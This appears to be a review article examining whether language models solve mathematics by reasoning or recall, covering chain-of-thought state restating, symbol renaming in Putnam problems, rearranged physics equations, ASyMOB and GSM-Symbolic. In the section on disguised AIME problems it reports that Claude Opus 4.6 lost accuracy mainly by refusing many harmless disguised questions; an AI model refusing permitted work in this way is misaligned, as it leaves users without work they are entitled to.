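The version that restated the equation after every operation answered 97.3 per cent of new problems correctly. The version that never restated it scored 58.7 per cent, hardly better than the 56.4 per cent of a version that wrote no working. Restating the equation makes the training examples longer, but the gap remained almost the same when the researchers gave the versions equal amounts of text. The best version's accuracy was mostly steady on problems of up to 12 operations, the longest in its training, and fell on longer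 ones, so in practice the steps did not combine as freely as the theory allows.

The working was also more faithful when it included the equations. With no interference, the version that restated every equation never reached a correct answer through wrong operations. For the version that wrote only operations, 16.6 per cent of correct answers followed working that did not lead to them.

### What happens after a random step

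Nadgir and colleagues also replaced some of the model's operations with random ones, with a fixed chance of doing so at each step. In the example above, they inserted "add 5 to both sides" after the first step. The model wrote −4(2x + 13) + 5 = −127, subtracted the 5 and went on to find x = 10. An inserted operation never changes the solution, because it applies to both sides, but the model has to undo it.

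The model often failed to do so. The table compares versions that restated the equation after every operation with versions that never did. The test set had 1,000 problems.

| Equation restated | Chance of a random operation at each step | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with a random operation in the working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every time | 20% | 333 | 26.4% |
| Never | 20% | 473 | 65.3% |
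| Every time | 30% | 190 | 34.2% |
| Never | 30% | 428 | 79.4% |

The version that never restated the equation was more robust because its answers depended less on its working. Nadgir and colleagues checked whether it skipped the inserted operations or silently corrected them, but neither explained its results. With interference, up to 35 per cent of its correct answers followed wrong working, compared with at most 3 per cent for the version that restated every equation.

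In further tests, that version relied heavily on what it had just written. If it wrote a wrong equation, it tended to carry the error into later ones, while versions that restated the equation less often were more likely to recover. When the researchers inserted an equation from a different problem, it usually ignored the earlier working and solved the new equation correctly. Nwadike and colleagues recommend this kind of test for finding out whether a model uses its steps.

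The drop may overstate how fragile such a model has to be. The training solutions went straight to the answer, so they gave the model no practice undoing a useless operation. Some insertions also left awkward fractions, such as 64/5 = −12x/5 − 44/5.

Nadgir and colleagues recommend restating the state moderately often, as a compromise between accuracy and robustness. Frequent restating also makes a derivation easier to check, because an error that carries through the working leaves a wrong line that a reader or a computer algebra system can find. When the answer does not depend on the working, checking the lines reveals little about the answer.

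The gain did not come from longer working alone. In a second task, the model answered questions about who believed what in a story with 20 events. Versions of the model that retold each event and listed the current facts and beliefs were right 86.6 per cent of the time, with a median of 852 tokens of working. Versions that retold each event but noted only what had just changed wrote 648 tokens and were right 43.8 per cent of the time.

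### How much earlier working larger models need

Nadgir and colleagues then looked for the same structure in two larger reasoning models from Alibaba, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, without training them further. They let each model see only the question and the most recent tokens of its working. The table shows how many recent tokens each model needed to keep 75 per cent of its normal accuracy on 192 problems from each test.

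| Test | Length of correct working | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | Over 992 tokens | 70 | 40 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | Over 4,027 tokens | 400 | 400 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Over 6,054 tokens | 900 | 600 |

With a window of recent tokens about a tenth as long as the average working, both models kept roughly 90 per cent of their accuracy on GSM8K and 80 per cent on MATH-500. On GPQA-Diamond, the smaller model kept 65 per cent and the larger one 80 per cent. The recency of the tokens mattered. When Qwen3-14B saw the same number of tokens chosen at random from its earlier working, it kept none of its accuracy on GSM8K and 2 per cent on MATH-500.

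These models can therefore do much of their working from the question and a short stretch of recent text, as a solver that moves from one state to the next would. But a model reciting a memorised solution could do the same, since the 32 tokens that Prashanth and colleagues used to prompt memorised passages would fit in a window of 70. The problems in all three tests are public, so good results with a short window don't show whether a model derives each line or remembers which line comes next.

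## Renaming symbols and rewriting familiar equations

Renaming the symbols in a public problem, or rearranging a well-known equation, can stop a model from retrieving a memorised solution. Renaming symbols should not make a problem harder, whereas inserting new parameters or numbers can. The effect is hard to measure, though, because a model often gives different answers to the same question.

### One problem in six versions

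In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) collected 1,051 problems set between 1938 and 2024 in the Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. For each problem, they made four surface renames, which change only the names of variables and parameters, and one kernel rewrite, which changes the setting and the answer but keeps the plan of the solution. They tested 18 models on the resulting collection, PutnamGAP.

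In a 1938 problem, a buoy is made of a cylinder and two equal cones, each as tall as the cylinder. The task is to find the shape with the greatest volume for a given surface area. The official solution uses r for the radius and h for the height of the cylinder.

| Version | Formula for the volume |
|---|---|
| Original | V = (5/3)π r² h |
| Descriptive names | volume = (5/3)π radius² altitude |
| Unrelated words | calendar = (5/3)π monument² daybreak |
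| Misleading names | surfacearea = (5/3)π perimeterlength² depthvalue |
| Garbled names | mnbvcxza = (5/3)π qzxwvtnp² yrklsfhd |

The kernel rewrite has one cone, half as tall as the cylinder, and counts the flat bottom as part of the surface. It can still be solved by writing the area and volume in terms of r and h, using the fixed area to eliminate one variable, differentiating and checking the endpoints. The best ratio k = h/r changes from 2√5/5 (about 0.89) to about 1.55, the only positive root of 15k³ − 32k² + 96k − 128 = 0.

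This problem cannot test renaming because the question is entirely in words. In the published record, all four renamed questions are identical to the original, and only the reference solutions differ. Renaming therefore cannot explain why a model solves one of these five questions and fails another.

### Making and checking the kernel rewrites

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 produced the kernel rewrites in five steps:

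1. It breaks the official solution into claims and records which claims depend on which.
2. It labels each claim with its method and leaves out the particular expressions. A proof that a + b ≥ 2√(ab), for example, uses "a square is never negative" and "move terms".
3. It replaces one of the objects in the problem, such as b with b + c.
4. It carries the change through all the dependent claims, which here gives a + b + c ≥ 2√(ab + ac).
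5. It turns the final claim into a new question.

Five runs of o3 then check the result, and all five have to approve it in two consecutive rounds. Of the 1,051 rewrites, 64 needed repairs before they passed. Hao and colleagues calculate that a flawed rewrite had less than a one in ten billion chance of passing. They assume the five runs make independent mistakes, which is unlikely for runs of the same model. A human audit of a tenth of the accepted rewrites is better evidence, and it found no substantive errors.

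### Scores on renamed and rewritten problems

A language model graded each solution against the reference. The table gives the percentage of correct solutions for five of the 18 models.

| Model | Original | Descriptive | Unrelated | Misleading | Garbled | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 75.2 | 74.3 | 72.8 | 72.9 | 63.5 |
| Grok 4 | 60.1 | 59.0 | 56.6 | 55.9 | 55.2 | 45.5 |
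| o3 | 51.5 | 52.8 | 47.6 | 49.5 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5 | 23.0 | 22.2 | 21.7 | 21.4 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 6.5 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

Renaming symbols lowered scores slightly, while kernel rewrites lowered them much more. Hao and colleagues report a median drop of 2.1 points for the most harmful kind of renaming and 10.3 points for kernel rewrites. Medians calculated from their scores for individual models are slightly larger, at about 3 and 12 points.

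In one of o3's failures, its plan went wrong when the problem was rewritten. The original problem asks for the length of the curve y² = x³ between two points, and o3 set up the correct integral. The rewrite asks for the length of part of y⁴ = 16x⁶, and o3 found the right endpoints but gave the straight-line distance between them.

Many kernel rewrites are also harder than the originals. The original buoy problem has a neat answer, while the rewrite leads to a cubic equation. Hao and colleagues used another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to compare the difficulty of each pair without access to any test results. It rated 537 pairs as equally hard and the rewrite as harder in 487. On the 537 equal pairs, average accuracy fell by only 3.4 points, from 21.5 to 18.1 per cent, compared with about 10 points on the full set. Renaming lowered average accuracy on the same problems by at most 2.0 points.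 Trouble carrying a plan into a new setting may therefore explain only a small part of the drop on the full set.

Contamination may also explain some of the drop in scores. An earlier public dataset contained 518 of the problems. The models' scores fell by an average of 12.1 points on kernel rewrites of those problems, compared with 7.7 points for the other 533. The models may have seen more of the first group during training, but the two groups could also differ in difficulty.

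### How a 40 per cent loss can accompany a three-point drop

Hao and colleagues also report a "capability-loss rate", the share of the problems a model originally solved that it fails after they are altered. The median rate is 40 per cent for renaming and 70 per cent for kernel rewrites.

A 40 per cent capability-loss rate can accompany a drop of a few points in accuracy only if models also solve many renamed problems that they failed in the original notation. The rate ignores these gains, but they can be calculated from the published figures. The 18 models solved 28.3 per cent of the original problems on average, and multiplying this by the loss rate for all models together gives the losses. Subtracting the observed drop in accuracy from the losses gives the gains.

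| Version | Lost per 100 problems | Gained per 100 problems | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive names | 8.5 | 7.7 | −0.8 |
| Garbled names | 10.1 | 6.9 | −3.2 |
| Kernel rewrite | 16.2 | 6.2 | −10.0 |

When variables were given clear, descriptive names such as "radius" and "altitude", models failed 30 per cent of the problems they had previously solved, but solved almost as many that they had previously failed. Repeating the original questions could produce the same pattern. If a model has a 60 per cent chance of solving each problem, on a second run it will on average fail 40 per cent of the problems it solved on the first, while its overall score stays the same. The share of solved problems that models then failed was only about six percentage points higher with garbled names than with descriptive ones, so the net change in score is a much better guide to the effect of notation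 than that share.

The direct check would be to run the originals twice and count how many answers change, but the main test asked each model each question only once. In a follow-up, DeepSeek-V4-Flash attempted the originals and kernel rewrites three times each. On the 87 problems usable in all three runs, its accuracy was 43.7, 43.7 and 40.2 per cent on the originals and 17.2, 21.8 and 20.7 per cent on the rewrites, so the drop on kernel rewrites was not an accident of one run. However, the follow-up did not repeat the renamed problems, and it gives the accuracy of each run but not the number of individual answers that changed.

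### Giving models the start of a solution

Another experiment does measure the effect of a second try. Hao and colleagues gave four models another attempt at problems they had solved in the original version but failed in an altered one. Some attempts included the start of an expert solution, up to its first equation. Others included the start of the model's own correct solution to the original, rewritten with the new names. The table shows the percentage of failures that each kind of attempt corrected.

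| Version | Problem alone | With expert start | With model's own start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive names | 26.7 | 44.1 | 31.4 |
| Unrelated words | 22.8 | 41.3 | 30.7 |
| Misleading names | 24.8 | 37.6 | 30.1 |
| Garbled names | 23.6 | 35.3 | 22.7 |
| Kernel rewrite | 15.8 | 23.3 | not tested |

About a quarter of the renaming failures disappeared when the model tried again. Giving it an expert start rescued clearly more of them than retrying did, but the effect of an expert start on kernel rewrites could be due to chance. Hao and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of failure differ. The evidence for this is thin, because the kernel test had far fewer cases and the proportions were similar. When only one of the two attempts succeeded, it was the one with the expert start in 15 of 21 cases for kernel rewrites and 90 of 118 for renamed problems.

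The model's own start did not help significantly. If unfamiliar names had been the main obstacle, a correct start written in those names should have helped more. The expert openings often supplied a mathematical idea, such as the general form of the answer or a good choice of coordinates. However, telling o3 to translate garbled names back into ordinary symbols raised its score from 48 to 58 on a sample of 100 problems, though a gain that large would occur by chance about one time in 13.

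A newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was still sensitive to both renaming and rewriting. On a sample of 100 problems, its accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points with descriptive names, 11.8 with garbled names and 23.7 on kernel rewrites. Missing answers reduced the samples to 76 to 87 pairs, and each question had only one scored answer. The drop for garbled names is a net loss of ten problems, which is too uncertain to show that newer models handle renaming worse.

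### Familiar physics equations in unfamiliar forms

Many physics formulas are well known in only one arrangement. In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) took 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures and used SymPy to solve them for a different variable. The same step turns the formula for a ball's range on level ground, R = v² sin(2θ)/g, into v = √(gR/sin(2θ)). The benchmark tests whether a model can find the equation that fits a table of data, given a description of the problem. A correct answer doesn't have to include a derivation.

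The best system found 31.5 per cent of the 111 rearranged equations. It combined GPT-4o-mini with a search program that used the data to improve its guesses. Without the data, no model found more than 7.2 per cent of them. Systems did considerably better on the original equations than on rearranged ones of similar complexity. Shojaee and colleagues attribute the difference to memorisation.

Some of that gap exists because the rearranged set excludes equations that a language model could guess without data, while the original set still contains famous formulas. The language models tested were also small or old even in 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

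### Addition with unfamiliar digits

Language models can fail even at addition when the notation is new. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked models to add two whole numbers up to 2⁶⁴, first in ordinary digits and then in symbols that replaced the digits, such as Y for 7. An earlier version of the paper, *Do PhD-level LLMs Truly Grasp Elementary Addition?*, reports accuracy between 73.8 and 99.8 per cent with digits and at most 7.5 per cent with symbols. Yan and colleagues also found more than 1,700 cases in which a model gave different answers to A + B and B + A.

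They conclude that the models match patterns instead of applying rules. The models' skill was certainly tied to ordinary digits, but even a solver with a sound rule for digits has to translate every symbol, add and translate back, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. Stating the rules of addition in the prompt lowered scores by 81.2 per cent on average, so the prompts may have caused some of the errors.

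*Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) describes fine-tuning Llama, Meta's language model, on addition with letters in place of digits. Even after this practice, the model still relied on similar sums from its training.

### Frontier models and disguised text

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a competition for American school students. It disguised each problem in 13 ways, all reversible by a simple program, and explained the method in the prompt wherever the problem needed decoding. Two of the disguises resemble renaming. One writes 3(p) for p, and the other swaps words for their opposites, with a note that "most" means "least". Others reverse the text, mix two problems together or arrange the letters in a grid.

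GPT-5.4 lost 3 per cent of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 per cent, mainly because it refused to answer many of the disguised questions. The worst of the five open-weight models lost 53 per cent. The models generally handled substituted words and symbols well and did worst when the disguise broke words into letters. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99 per cent on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along rows, but 65 per cent when it ran up and down columns. The mathematics was the same, so the lost points reflect difficulty reading the question.

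Each model attempted every problem 8 or 16 times, so these averages are steadier than single runs. But they do not rule out recall, because the decoded text is a public competition problem.

### Equivalent theorems in Lean

Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, so no LLM judge is needed. In *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) took 488 Lean theorems and made 5 to 15 versions of each, certified in Lean as equivalent. The versions differ in notation, the order of terms or simple algebra, so the results do not isolate the effect of renaming variables. Each language model attempted every version 64 times.

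With eight attempts per theorem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved 78.4 per cent of the original theorems in one half of the set and 71.1 per cent of randomly chosen rewrites. In the other half, its score fell from 61.7 to 59.7 per cent. Olejniczak and colleagues suggest that the drop was larger in the first half because developers use it to choose between versions of their models, which favours versions suited to the wording of those theorems.

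Notation and form can matter a great deal for individual problems even when they barely change the average success rate. For instance, the prover failed all 64 attempts at one original theorem but succeeded in all 16 attempts at a rewrite. The failures suggest a success rate below 5 per cent and the successes one above 80 per cent, a difference that luck cannot explain.

This suggests spreading attempts over several versions. If pᵢ is the chance of proving version i in one attempt, then m attempts at each of K versions give at least one proof with probability

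1 − (1 − p₁)ᵐ(1 − p₂)ᵐ … (1 − p_K)ᵐ.

Splitting a model's attempts between equivalent versions of a theorem can improve its chance of finding a proof. If the model can never prove one version but proves another half the time, eight attempts at the first will all fail, while four at each will produce a proof with probability 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent. The rewriting steps then turn that proof into a proof of the original theorem. With 64 attempts per theorem, this method raised DeepSeek-Prover's score on a set of transformed inequalities from 37.3 to 45.5 per cent. It works because Lean can identify a correct proof among many failures, which is much harder to do with ordinary written derivations.

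### Designing a network that ignores names

Training on more varied notation should make a model less sensitive to symbol names, but it cannot guarantee that the model will treat every new name alike. *MAMUT* (Drechsel, Reusch and Herbold, 2025) describes a program that generates such training data. The program can turn (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² into (λ + Z)² = λ² + 2λZ + Z², reorder the terms, or produce a similar-looking but false formula for contrast.

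In *Names Don't Matter*, Işık and Li (2026) designed a symbol-invariant transformer and proved that renaming the symbols in its input renames them in the output and changes nothing else. The transformer makes a separate copy of the input for each symbol that could have another name. For the formula "a and not b", the copy for a is "this and not other", and the copy for b is "other and not this". Renaming a and b as p and q produces the same two copies. The network processes all copies with the same weights and combines them by averaging, so their order does not matter.

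They tested the design on logic problems in which the network has to find true or false values that satisfy a formula. In one experiment, they renamed symbols in the training data so that the symbols always first appeared in the same order. An ordinary transformer trained on this data solved 41.6 per cent of normal test problems, compared with 95.6 per cent after normal training. The new design, trained on the same restricted data, solved 98.0 per cent.

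GPT-5.2, a general model, solved 99.7 per cent of these problems, but its answers changed when Işık and Li renamed the symbols. For formulas with five symbols, almost every renaming led to a different answer, even after they translated the names back. Many formulas have several correct answers, so these changes rarely made GPT-5.2 wrong. Some of the variation might also appear if GPT-5.2 were given the same formula twice.

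The guarantee requires more computation as the number of symbols grows, and Işık and Li tested no more than ten. In physics, some letters have meanings fixed by convention, so the network would also need a way to distinguish them from letters that can be renamed. It also cannot introduce a new interchangeable symbol, which a derivation does with a step such as "let k = h/r".

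## Adding parameters, numbers and disguised identities to a problem

Adding a parameter changes the answer itself, whereas renaming a variable changes only the letters in it. A model that has stored the published answer can therefore no longer solve the problem by copying it once a parameter is added. But the new parameter also makes the problem longer to work out, so accuracy may fall for either reason.

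*ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2026) makes changes of this kind to university-level mathematics problems. The benchmark contains 35,368 problems built from 100 seed problems. Almost all of the text is formulas, so a model cannot fail by misreading the story in a word problem.

### One integral in four forms

Integrating by parts twice gives, apart from the constant of integration,

∫x²eˣ dx = eˣ(x² − 2x + 2).

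Shalyt and colleagues use this integral to show what counts as a fair change. With a parameter F in the exponent, it becomes

∫x²e^(Fx) dx = e^(Fx)(F²x² − 2Fx + 2)/F³.

Differentiating the right-hand side confirms the result. The product rule gives

e^(Fx)[F(F²x² − 2Fx + 2) + 2F²x − 2F]/F³.

The square bracket expands to F³x² − 2F²x + 2F + 2F²x − 2F. The last four terms cancel, and dividing F³x² by F³ leaves x²e^(Fx), as it should. The method is the same as before, with one extra substitution, t = Fx. The answer also requires F to be nonzero, a condition the seed lacked.

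One can then replace F with a large whole number, such as 838,310. The answer keeps its form, but F² is now about 7 × 10¹¹ and F³ about 5.9 × 10¹⁷. A solver can avoid most of this arithmetic by keeping the letter until the last line and substituting the number there, so anyone who can solve the version with the letter should also be able to solve this one.

The last form replaces F with an expression equal to 1, such as sin²(−Ax) + cos²(Ax). Squaring removes the minus sign and the two squares add to 1, so the problem reduces to the seed and has the same answer. A solver who misses the identity has no obvious way to evaluate the integral.

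Shalyt and colleagues exclude insertions that would change the problem too much. For example, replacing x² with x^(2B) leads to an answer containing the incomplete gamma function, which takes quite different skills.

### From 100 seeds to 35,368 problems

Shalyt and colleagues took 55 seed problems from published test sets and olympiads and wrote the other 45 themselves. The seeds cover integrals, limits, series, differential equations and hypergeometric functions. For each seed, they worked out by hand a version with two to five added parameters. A program then removed the parameters in every possible combination and replaced the remaining letters with numbers or identities.

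| Kind of problem | What stands in the added places | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Nothing | 100 |
| Symbolic | Letters | 1,348 |
| Numeric | Random whole numbers of up to ten digits, in one place or in all | 4,590 |
| Variance | Random two- or three-digit numbers in every place, 100 sets per seed | 10,000 |
| Equivalence | Expressions equal to 1, in one place or in all | 19,330 |

The identities come in easy and hard versions. A hard one is sinh(log(Ax + √(A²x² + 1)))/(Ax). The logarithm is the inverse sinh of Ax, so the expression reduces to Ax/(Ax), which is 1. The models could simplify every identity correctly on its own, so any extra difficulty comes from embedding the identities in a larger problem.

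### Scores by kind of change

The percentages below are for models working without code. SymPy, the computer algebra system, attempted the same problems.

| Solver | Seed | Symbolic | Numeric | Variance | Equivalence | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 95 | 71.8 | 78.1 | 76.8 | 79.0 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 75.9 | 72.6 | 69.5 | 84.7 | 78.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 78.8 | 76.7 | 75.2 | 80.1 | 78.3 |
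| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87 | 69.7 | 64.1 | 51.2 | 53.4 | 54.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 58.8 | 38.7 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78 | 64.2 | 59.5 | 48.2 | 39.2 | 45.4 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 34.5 | 32.3 | 21.6 | 9.3 | 16.8 |
| SymPy | 100 | 56.7 | 65.2 | 57.8 | 21.9 | 39.2 |

The newest of these models date from 2025, and several generations have followed them. Across all 18 set-ups that Shalyt and colleagues tested, the average score fell from 74.6 per cent on the seeds to 46.8 per cent on the whole benchmark. More than half the benchmark's problems are equivalence variants, so the score on the whole benchmark depends mostly on them. Averages calculated from the published table are 58 per cent for symbolic variants, 57 per cent for numeric variants and 42 per cent for equivalence variants.

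The three strongest models lost more accuracy on symbolic variants, which add letters to the seed problem, than on equivalence variants, which disguise it with identities. An equivalence variant has the same answer as its seed, so a model that recognises the identity can still use a memorised answer, while a symbolic variant needs a new one. Recall would produce this pattern, but so would the difficulty of symbolic variants, because an answer with letters is longer and offers more chances for error.

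Part of the drop may also come from the two averages weighting the seeds differently. A seed with two added parameters produces three symbolic variants and a seed with five produces 31, but each seed counts once in the seed average. If the seeds with more parameters are harder, the symbolic average will be lower than the seed average even for a solver unaffected by the added parameters. Comparing each variant with its own seed would remove this effect.

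The first version of ASyMOB, from May 2025, had 17,092 problems and showed a steeper drop, which Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, puts at 50.4 per cent on average for most models. The averages in the 2026 version give a drop of about 37 per cent. The two versions contain different sets of problems, so neither number is a fixed property of the models.

### The jump among the strongest models

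Shalyt and colleagues measure resilience by dividing a model's score on the whole benchmark by its score on the seed problems. Without code, resilience is 0.82 or 0.83 for o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, and at most 0.63 for every other model. Yet Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the other models, scores only seven points below DeepSeek-R1 on the seed problems. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that the strongest models may have undergone a "regime shift" in robustness, meaning that they generalise in a way that weaker models do not.

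Ordinary slips could produce much of the same jump. Suppose that a variant takes four times as many steps as its seed, and that slips are independent. A model that solves a seed with probability s then solves the variant with probability s⁴. A model with a seed score of 95 would solve 81 per cent of variants, and one with a seed score of 87 would solve 57 per cent, close to the observed 78 and 55. Four is the factor that fits the top scores, and it fits lower scores less well, predicting 39 per cent for GPT-4.1 instead of 49. Seed scores are also imprecise, because each model answered the 100 seeds only once, which gives a score of 95 a margin of about four points either way. Even so, a small gain in reliability per step can look like a new kind of ability.

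All three of the strongest models are reasoning models, and the DeepSeek results suggest that reasoning training helps. DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as V3, but R1 scored 80.1 per cent on equivalence variants while V3 scored 39.2 per cent. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a version of V3 trained to write formal proofs, scored 39.8 per cent. Mathematical training alone therefore did little for this kind of problem, while training in extended working roughly doubled the score. Longer working lets a model simplify an expression before integrating it.

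### Code and computer algebra

Some of the models could run Python. Shalyt and colleagues tested these twice, once telling them to use Python and once telling them not to.

| Model | Seed, no code | Seed, code | Variance, no code | Variance, code | Equivalence, no code | Equivalence, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40 | 76 | 21.6 | 59.3 | 9.3 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79 | 83 | 58.8 | 62.8 | 38.7 | 31.3 |
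| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 87 | 69.5 | 62.6 | 84.7 | 73.2 |
| o4-mini | 95 | 92 | 76.8 | 72.8 | 79.0 | 78.6 |

On problems with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-4o kept 54 per cent of its seed score without code and 78 per cent with it, so much of the original drop was probably due to trouble with calculation. Code helped it far less on disguised identities. The stronger models did slightly or clearly worse with code. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that a simple call to SymPy cannot solve most of the problems these models still fail.

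SymPy's scores support that explanation. It solved only 21.9 per cent of the equivalence variants, and it does not recognise two of the five hard identities as equal to 1. WolframAlpha, an online system built on the same technology as Mathematica, gave a wrong answer to one limit problem with three added letters. Some models solved problems that these systems failed to solve.

On one integral in the benchmark, GPT-4o considered a correct substitution but still reached a wrong answer, and the computer algebra systems could not solve the integral as written. Shalyt and colleagues then told GPT-4o to simplify the integral by substitution first and write code for the simplified version, which Mathematica solved. Mathematica had failed in a similar way on the multiplied-out polynomial in Lample and Charton's test. The hybrid solution is one example with a 2024 model, so it shows that the combination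 can work, but not that current models need it.

### Lost recall or extra work

Shalyt and colleagues conclude that the drops suggest "reliance on pattern memorization". SymPy's results are the clearest reason to doubt this. SymPy has no training text or stored benchmark answers, yet its score fell from 100 per cent to 39.2, a larger proportional fall than the average model's. Its perfect seed score is partly an artefact, because Shalyt and colleagues checked every seed with computer algebra before including it. The fall still shows that these changes can make a solver fail even if it never memorised the seeds.

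The models did worse when a letter was added to a question than when a one-digit number was, though both add the same number of characters. Shalyt and colleagues take this as evidence that the models struggle with the substitution and not just with longer text. But questions of equal length can need different amounts of working, which could also explain the result. If F is 3, the integral above is e^(3x)(9x² − 6x + 2)/27, and the solver can simplify the numbers at each step. If F is left as a letter, the solver has to carry its powers through to the answer.

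One group of variants replaces every added letter with 1, so the integrand x²e^(Fx) becomes x²e^(1x) and the solver only has to ignore the 1. Shalyt and colleagues report that this made some expressions only 3 or 4 per cent longer, but in some cases a model lost between half and all of its correct answers. Extra algebra cannot explain that drop. Possible explanations include a failure to recall a memorised form, a general sensitivity to odd formatting, and ordinary variation between attempts.

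Another experiment put the seed and its answer in the prompt before the model attempted a variant. For GPT-4o, this raised scores by 27 per cent on variants with only 1s added, but by only 5.1 per cent on harder ones with three letters or three-digit numbers. The gains for Llama-Nemotron, an open model from Nvidia, were 43.5 and 6.8 per cent, while Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 2 per cent on both. Shalyt and colleagues infer that leaked seeds would hardly affect scores on the harder variants. That is reasonable, but a leak would still raise the seed score and so widen the gap, which means the size of the gap depends on contamination as well as skill.

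The benchmark could support a better test, because 55 of its 100 seeds were public before it existed and 45 were new. If the models had memorised answers, replacing letters with 1s should lower their scores more on the public seeds than on the new ones. Extra work should lower scores equally on both, since the replacement adds hardly any. Shalyt and colleagues do not report the drop separately for the two groups. The test would need several attempts at each problem, because each seed has only one such variant, and it would apply only to models trained before the new seeds went online. It would also not detect memorised templates, which can fit a new seed as well as an old one.

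In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) instead generate algebra problems in which one source of difficulty, such as the number of digits, the depth of nesting or the kind of operation, increases while eight others stay at their minimum. In a trial with a small Qwen model, scores on most operations followed the expected order of difficulty, but the model scored 100 per cent on logarithms, which were rated fairly hard. Patil and colleagues suspect that it was recalling familiar values such as ln 1 = 0 and ln e = 1. Varying one source of difficulty at a time can therefore reveal recall that a single overall score would hide.

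### GSM-Symbolic and larger numbers

The best-known experiment that changes the numbers in problems is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned 100 school arithmetic questions from the GSM8K test into templates and filled each with new names and numbers in 50 ways. Of the 25 models tested, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing the names, which had little effect. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically. GPT-4o's score, however, dropped only negligibly.

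Agreement among 21 models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions were slightly easier than their replacements, nearly every model would do better on them. Mirzadeh and colleagues said they had kept the numbers in a similar range, but Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the numbers in the new versions were larger.

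They then reran 20 of the open models and fitted a formula to each model's answers:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × variant + c × γ.

Here a is each template's baseline, which allows some questions to be harder than others. "Variant" is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version. γ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the question, so a question that contains 5, 20 and 300 has a γ of about 4.5. A negative b means that new versions are harder for some reason other than the size of their numbers, and a negative c means that larger numbers make questions harder.

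Without γ, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change, and including γ removed the significance for four of those eight. The effect of large numbers disappeared when the models wrote code instead of calculating in words. *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga, 2025) likewise found that models given new numbers often failed in the arithmetic. For two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned in training.

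A drop that is not statistically significant may still be real, and 100 original questions are too few to detect a small one. The rerun also tested only small, old models. The method is more useful than the count of eight, and the same formula would suit the ASyMOB data with an extra term for public seeds.

Models can also be compared with people, since an adult who struggles with a reworded school problem has not usually memorised the original. Negi, Puccetti and Esuli (2026), in *GSM-Identity*, rewrote GSM8K questions using mathematical equivalences and gave them to people and models. Models with about 7 billion parameters reacted much as people did, and those with more than 70 billion were more accurate and less affected. By contrast, *GSM-SEM* (2026) reports consistent drops for 14 models on rewritten questions that keep the original calculations and answers. Those drops cannot be due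 to harder arithmetic, but they might be due to harder wording.

### Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without code

Kutakh tested a newer small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 1,000 pairs of original and altered GSM-Symbolic questions. Its accuracy fell from 97.9 to 96.6 per cent when it reasoned in words, from 97.2 to 95.5 when it wrote one program, and from 96.4 to 95.0 when it wrote and ran code one step at a time. The methods did not differ significantly in how many answers changed (p = 0.096).

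Using code did not help here, probably because Haiku 4.5 already does school arithmetic reliably without it. Code also cannot correct a misreading of the question, since the computer accurately carries out the wrong calculation.

In one question, Allan has 40 cannoli and twice as much corn. He buys 60 more cannoli and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". If that means 40 fewer than the 60 he just bought, he ends up with 200 items. If it means 40 fewer than the 100 he now has, he ends up with 240. All three methods almost always gave the expected answer to the original question. On 11 altered versions, both code methods failed nine times and reasoning in words failed twice. Kutakh attributes this to code being more likely to set a problem up wrongly, but this question has two reasonable readings, so an answer marked wrong may not be a mistake.

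### Clauses that may not be irrelevant

Ambiguity matters even more for the most quoted result from GSM-Symbolic. Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause to each question that seemed relevant but was not supposed to affect the answer, and accuracy dropped by as much as 65 per cent. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9 to 63.0 per cent. They took this as evidence that models turn every number in a question into an operation.

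In March 2026, researchers repeated the test on GPT-4o and two newer models from Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released the added clauses, so the researchers had Opus 4.6 write new ones, which gave 945 usable questions. At first the drop was about as large as in 2024. They then asked GPT-5.5 whether each clause might reasonably change the calculation, and kept only the 117 it judged irrelevant. On those, the drop was between zero and two points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

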